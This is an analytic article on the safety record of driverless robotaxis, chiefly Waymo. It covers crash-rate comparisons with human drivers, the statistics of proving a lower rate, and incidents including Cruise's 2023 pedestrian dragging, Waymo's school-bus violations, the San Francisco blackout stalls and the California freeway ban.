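The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, supported a study by Teoh and colleagues. They handled unreported crashes differently, asking for each crash report whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Across all companies, they judged 577 of 736 crashes too minor for a police call. They kept the 79 doubtful cases, which raises the driverless cars' crash count.

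That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75, and 81 per cent for crashes with non-fatal injuries. Judging short and partly redacted reports is subjective, but each judgement required two of the three researchers to agree or all three to discuss it.

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer crashes. Their human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, and show about 1.3 injury-crash involvements per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark probably better represents the streets its cars used, but both are reasonable and they differ by a factor of three and a half, so any single percentage should be treated as approximate. Waymo's injury-crash rate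 was still 76 per cent below the lower benchmark.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo's cars sometimes driving empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be hurt. Nobody was on board the Waymo in 31 of its 64 crashes. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 6 of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the other 33. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as those with occupied ones, there would have been about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. The rate would then have been 66 per cent below the human one, instead of the 75 per cent recorded. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and they deploy 95 per cent less often than those in human-driven cars.

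The other check uses insurance claims. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compares liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. A liability claim comes from someone who holds the other side responsible, so it gives some indication of fault, which a crash count doesn't. According to Waymo, its cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

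The researchers repeated the comparison with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found reductions of 86 and 90 per cent. These results imply that drivers of the newer cars had only about 15 to 20 per cent fewer claims than everyone else. This suggests that Waymo's advantage over an ageing fleet of human-driven cars does not come mainly from automatic emergency braking, as critics quoted by Infobae suspect it does. However, Waymo collaborated on the study, so it is not a fully independent check.

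### How many miles prove a rate

A fleet can go a long time without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is

e^(−rm)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, an evaluator needs this chance to be no more than 0.05. That requires rm to be at least ln 20, which is about 3, so

m ≈ 3 ÷ r

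Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock published this calculation at RAND in 2016. The same formula gives the mileage for more common outcomes:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate | Event-free miles needed to show less than a fifth of it |
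|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 4 million |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 9.3 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 71 million |
| Death, US average | 0.0109 | 275 million | 1.4 billion |

The 275 million miles is a minimum for a fleet with no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million, and a second to nearly 580 million. In Britain, where Koopman and Widen put the rate at one death per 192 million miles, a fleet would need about 575 million miles even with no deaths.

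One of RAND's scenarios uses a threshold of 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. A fleet that safe would typically have to drive about 22 billion miles before its record showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that it had fewer deaths per mile. Waymo now adds around 50 million miles a quarter, so at that rate it would need more than a century.

Waymo has now driven more than enough miles to support the claim that its cars are in fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The mileage is also enough to support the claim for serious-injury crashes across the five areas combined, but not in each area separately. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a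 15 per cent chance of having none.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no report of a fatal crash involving any driverless or test vehicle between July 2021 and December 2024, but human-driven vehicles on comparable streets would have been in only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo does not yet separate deaths from serious injuries, and says it lacks the mileage to find a significant difference. It counts three crashes up to June 2026 that caused death or serious injury, leaving out any for which it could not get the police report in time.

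Whether three would be a good result depends on the benchmark. The national average implies about three deaths in 271 million miles. But Teoh and colleagues' data give 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, which implies about six such vehicles over the same distance. Waymo's advantage over that rate would be statistically significant with none or one, but not with two or three.

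### A driver who is always paying attention

Waymo uses a reference driver that, like Britain's standard, excludes drunk and distracted people. NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", is a computer model of a driver who is watching the danger as it develops but has ordinary human reflexes. Its response time starts when the other road user does something unexpected, so it responds more quickly to a sudden swerve than to a gradual drift. In the braking-only model in UN Regulation No. 157, the response time instead starts once the other vehicle has moved a fixed distance sideways.

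Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later tested NIEON and the software on a set of these crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022). In the responding role, NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, while the software avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent.

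The difference in crashes avoided is one in eight, based on a small set of crashes in a single suburb. Waymo developed both the driving software and the NIEON model used for comparison. This comparison is still closer to the "careful and competent" standard than the crash rates are, although NIEON doesn't anticipate hazards and responds only after a conflict has begun.

Waymo also uses NIEON to judge new software before release. NIEON doesn't provide a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

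Some arithmetic can partly fill this gap. Suppose attentive, sober drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles. For their injury-crash rate to be as low as Waymo's, the other 10 per cent of driving would have to produce about 84 per cent of all injury crashes. If that 10 per cent produced half, the attentive drivers' rate would be 56 per cent of the average for all drivers, about three times Waymo's. Leaving out the worst drivers would certainly narrow the difference, but it seems unlikely to erase it.

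### Waymo's data and its choice of roads

Waymo analyses its own crash record, which is an obvious reason for doubt, but the crash reports are compulsory and NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves some out. Waymo also links each crash in its analysis to the public report so that others can repeat the calculation. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, however, and even Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's figures. If Waymo overstated its mileage by 10 per cent, its true injury rate would be 10 per cent higher and the reduction would be 80 per cent instead of 82, so only an enormous error could reverse the result.

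IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also told reporters that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could start reading them. They want one main record per crash, standard codes for damage and injury, and mandatory reporting of mileage by month and place.

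Other companies publish too little data for the same comparison. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample that a person might have reported to the police. Without Cruise's full mileage, it is impossible to tell whether that is a good or bad record. California collected some mileage from both Waymo and Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, far too few to draw conclusions about serious injuries.

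*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, and the fleet's total crash rate is lower, then its intersection crash rate must be lower by a larger percentage. The method covers every company that reports to NHTSA, and its results are in the same direction as Waymo's. However, it can't show whether a fleet crashes less often overall, because a fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers in every situation would have the same mix of crashes as they do.

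Waymo's cars also avoid many difficult conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow. These limits don't make the comparison unfair, since the benchmark comes from the same places, but they do restrict where it applies. According to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in rural Pennsylvania.

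The comparison still does not account for time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, about 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that covers the whole day is too strict.

### When a better average is not enough

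Koopman and Widen argue that a lower injury total is necessary but not sufficient, partly because the law judges each act separately. A person with 40 years of perfect driving is still guilty if they run a red light while drunk and hit someone. Koopman and Widen want the same rule for software, making the manufacturer answerable when its car drives in a way that would be negligent in a human. On this view, avoiding 841 injury crashes would not be a defence if Waymo caused one through negligence.

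One reply is that a regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet has to consider everyone it might hurt or spare, while a court deals with one victim. The two approaches can coexist, as they do for medicines. But the crash figures don't show whether the cars drive negligently, because a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus isn't counted unless it hurts someone.

Koopman and Widen also object to counting only crashes that are the software's fault, because a fleet that brakes for no visible reason could be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers and never be to blame. They therefore want both at-fault crashes and total crashes to be below the human rate. Waymo's total crash rate is below it, and the insurance claims are the closest evidence that its at-fault rate is too. Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40 per cent less often than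 into human-driven cars. This is evidence against the rear-end scenario, although the uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference.

Koopman and Widen illustrate how risk can shift between groups with the example of a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Waymo's figures show no such shift between broad groups, with large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues' results for cyclists are less conclusive. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected, and the interval runs from 62 per cent fewer than expected to more than three times as many. Neither source gives separate rates for children, wheelchair users or people working at the roadside, the kinds of groups Koopman and Widen have in mind.

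Averages can also hide changes over time. Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software to get a large enough sample, but each update changes the behaviour of thousands of cars at once. At the current rate, a quarter's driving produces an average of about 0.5 serious-injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the next quarter would probably still bring one such crash or none, so the count wouldn't reveal the change. A doubling would be easier to detect in injury crashes of all kinds, which would rise from about 34 to 67 a quarter.

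The rates are also per mile, so a city's injuries could still rise if robotaxis took many passengers from trains. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that traffic would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased.

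## Incidents that changed what is demanded: Cruise in 2023, Waymo in 2025 and 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, although Waymo was reporting 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban followed two incidents, one of them in a construction zone, where Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Incidents like these barely change a crash rate, but a single one can show that every car in a fleet has the same fault, or that a company has not told officials what it knows.

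### The Cruise car that moved after a crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, which made her injuries worse. Cruise said that the car could not have avoided hitting her, but that its software had wrongly classed the frontal collision as a side impact.

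After a side impact, the software moved the car out of traffic. The aim was sensible, because a car stopped in a lane can cause a second crash. But moving is safe only if the person the car hit is out of its way, and the software moved the car without determining where she was.

Anyone writing a rule on whether a driverless car should move after a collision has to compare the risk of a second crash if it stays with the risk of dragging someone if it moves. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a second crash, and that dragging someone does ten times as much harm as that crash would. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is underneath it is below 1 in 10,000. Few developers could show that their software classifies collisions that reliably, since they have hardly any recordings of people under cars. It is easier to defend a fixed rule that a car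 stays still after hitting a person until a human has confirmed where that person is. UN Regulation No. 185 is stricter and requires the vehicle to stay in place after any collision until a road safety agent directs it to move.

Many training set-ups could not teach a controller this rule, because they end the simulated trip at the crash. The developer would have to continue the simulation after the crash, with the pedestrian lying in front of, beside or under the car, and penalize any movement that touches her. An evaluator would need the same scenes to test the controller. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

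### What Cruise told regulators

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, according to the software engineer Luu's summary of the case. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, also suspended a permit. By then regulators were asking about Cruise's honesty as well as its software.

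In several meetings with regulators, Cruise employees who knew about the dragging tried to explain the crash by showing a video of it, but the video didn't play properly, according to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*. The company also tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but only part of it arrived. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) attributes this to "internet connectivity issues".

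Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise paid to investigate, found no intentional deception. It did find that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations. In 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding of no intentional deception.

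Candour matters because most evidence about driverless cars comes from the companies that run them. Crash counts, safety cases and the in-service reports required by UN rules are much less useful if a company can leave out the worst part of an event. Video is a poor way to disclose an injury because it relies on the viewer to notice it. A regulator could instead require the company to report in writing, by a fixed deadline, every way it knows its vehicle hurt someone or made an injury worse. This requirement has to fall on the company because no training objective for the driving system can ensure such disclosure.

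### School buses and two conflicting rules

When an American school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report that one Waymo had failed to do so.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and drove it on to make way.

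| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the new software release, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts: the first known case |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
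| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board considers data that include how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. School officials counted more violations, though the fault may not have caused all of them. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology.

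The expectation is simple, but a change to a different part of the software caused the fault. Tests of the prediction method alone might have shown only an improvement. To catch the fault, engineers would have to replay a library of school-bus encounters through the whole system after every update, running each one until the stop arm retracts. A car that stops correctly but sets off again ten seconds later would pass a test based on a four-second scene like those in NAVSIM.

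A reward that subtracts points for blocking a bus and more points for passing one could also lead a car to pass a stopped school bus, because after a long enough wait the penalty for blocking would exceed the penalty for passing. Ranking the rule against passing above the rule against blocking avoids this. Waymo's fix has a similar effect, because its cars no longer prioritise moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

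### Whether the fix worked

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, two months after the update, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker in Michigan received a query from the car about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms.

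This was a different fault from the one in the recall, so the fix may have worked as designed and still left children exposed. The test has to include the remote worker too. An evaluator could show remote staff recordings of buses and count the wrong answers, giving more weight to a wrong "no" than to a wrong "yes", which only makes the passengers wait briefly. If one worker wrongly says "no" in 1 of every 200 cases, requiring a second to agree before the car moves would reduce that to 1 in 40,000 if their errors are unrelated, but a blurred image could mislead both.

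On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation and police acting on it. Data on how often its cars pass stopped school buses illegally would be better evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

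### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure that began with a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

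*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymos were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had 1,593 stalls lasting more than two minutes. In more than 96 per cent of those stalls, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

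One stalled Waymo blocked traffic at the substation fire, so firefighters had to move it before other units could get in. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire crew on the way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

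None of this harm would appear in Waymo's crash rate. The failure was also correlated, meaning that many vehicles failed together because they shared a cause. If each of the 829 cars had an independent 1 per cent chance of being stuck at any moment, about eight would be stuck on average, and the chance of more than 30 being stuck at once would be about one in a billion. That calculation does not hold when all the cars run the same software, meet the same dark traffic signals and wait for the same group of remote workers.

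Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers and each request takes two minutes. On a normal day, each car asks for help every two hours and about 13 workers are busy. In a power cut, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can answer only 600 requests an hour, so each car waits about 70 minutes each time. Doubling the staff would reduce the wait to 30 minutes, and eliminating the queue would take more than 130 workers.

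Making the cars ask for help less often is cheaper. If training doesn't penalise requests, nothing discourages a learned controller from asking whenever it is unsure. A developer could subtract points for each request, and more when the queue is long, but the car would then cross some junctions on weaker evidence. Where there is room at the kerb, teaching the car to pull over before asking involves less of a trade-off between safety and reliability. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, which remote workers may struggle to resolve if they deal with each car separately. Testing one car at one junction with its signals out would miss these problems, so an evaluator would have to simulate the whole fleet with a limited number of remote workers and a third of the city's signals switched off.

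Waymo promised a fleet-wide software update within days, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Some of California's new rules implement a law that predates the power cut. The rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that answers in time may still miss the two-minute limit if a car is waiting for a remote worker. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require broader data reporting, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

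San Francisco wants more, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. It points out that the hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

The city also wants information. At a public meeting in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later disclosed the totals and in March apologised to city supervisors, but it still would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. Waymo gave the state commission more detail but claimed confidentiality, so the city's emergency planners cannot see it. Claiming confidentiality is lawful, unlike filing a false report. But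 planners who know only that 96 per cent of the stoppages ended without a retrieval cannot tell whether those stoppages lasted three minutes or an hour.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the collision in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A summary of a press report, McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), gives the impact speed as less than 6 mph.

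The car was travelling at 17 mph, within the speed limit, and reacted quickly. If it took half a second to respond, braked at 7 metres per second squared and hit her at 6 mph, she must have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead, ignoring her own movement. A human driver at the same speed who took 1.6 seconds to respond would have hit her before slowing down. The same Waymo travelling at 15 mph would have stopped in about 6.6 metres, just short of her.

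The Waymo therefore compares well with a human driver on reactions, but might not on anticipation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) investigates whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Nobody has specified what speed that phrase requires. To train for such caution, a developer could lower the car's target speed near schools at the start and end of the school day, or hide children between queued vehicles in simulation so that the car learns to anticipate them. Tests would also need to include such scenes and measure the car's speed before any child appears.

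NHTSA is also examining what happened after the impact. Early evidence suggests that Waymo responded better than Cruise did. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote worker called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to riders in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars were involved in 13 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that in the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard, much as a reasonable rule had overridden a more important one in the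 school-bus incidents.

Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and later resumed the service. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV also noted they had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere.

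Road workers expect drivers to stay out of a closed lane whether or not anyone is standing in it, so a test that counts only collisions is too weak. A better test would count every entry into a closed lane, across many layouts of cones, signs and police vehicles, including layouts not used in training. Some scenes should also put a hazard beside the closure, so the car must slow down or stop instead of moving into the work area.

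The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, but it has not published a pass mark. Restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves, has become the usual interim measure. For example, when Waymo recalled cars that might drive into standing water, it tightened their weather limits while engineers worked on the software, according to NHTSA. Regulators have also widened Waymo's limits. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's safety plan for a larger service area.

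### Whether reacting to single events costs lives

If driverless cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, taking them off the road after a widely shared video could hurt more people than it protects. At Waymo's current mileage, suspending the whole fleet for a month would lead to about 50 more injury crashes if human drivers covered the same distance on the same streets. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer made a related point, citing 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

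Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. If this had moved 100,000 miles a month back to human drivers, the published rates imply about one extra injury crash every three months. At five violations a month, the halt would prevent more injury crashes than it caused only if at least one violation in 16 would have hurt someone. That seems unlikely, since none of the known violations did. Human drivers did no better that January morning in Austin, when five other vehicles passed the same bus.

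Counting crashes equally is unfair to the school district, though, because a car that hits a child in the road is likely to do more harm than an average injury crash. Instead of halting or doing nothing, Waymo could also have routed cars away from streets where buses were loading, which would have added a few minutes to passengers' trips and moved very few miles to human drivers. A fault in shared software is also a reason to act before anyone is hurt, because every car will repeat it until engineers fix it, which they can do across the fleet within weeks.

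The freeway ban on Waymo is easier to defend than the suspension of Cruise. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so its 82 per cent reduction is not evidence about the roads California barred it from, and the company could still carry passengers on city streets. Cruise's suspension stopped its entire driverless service, although the software problem concerned only what a car does after hitting someone. A narrower order might have been enough if the software had been the only problem, but regulators could not write one while they doubted what the company was telling them.
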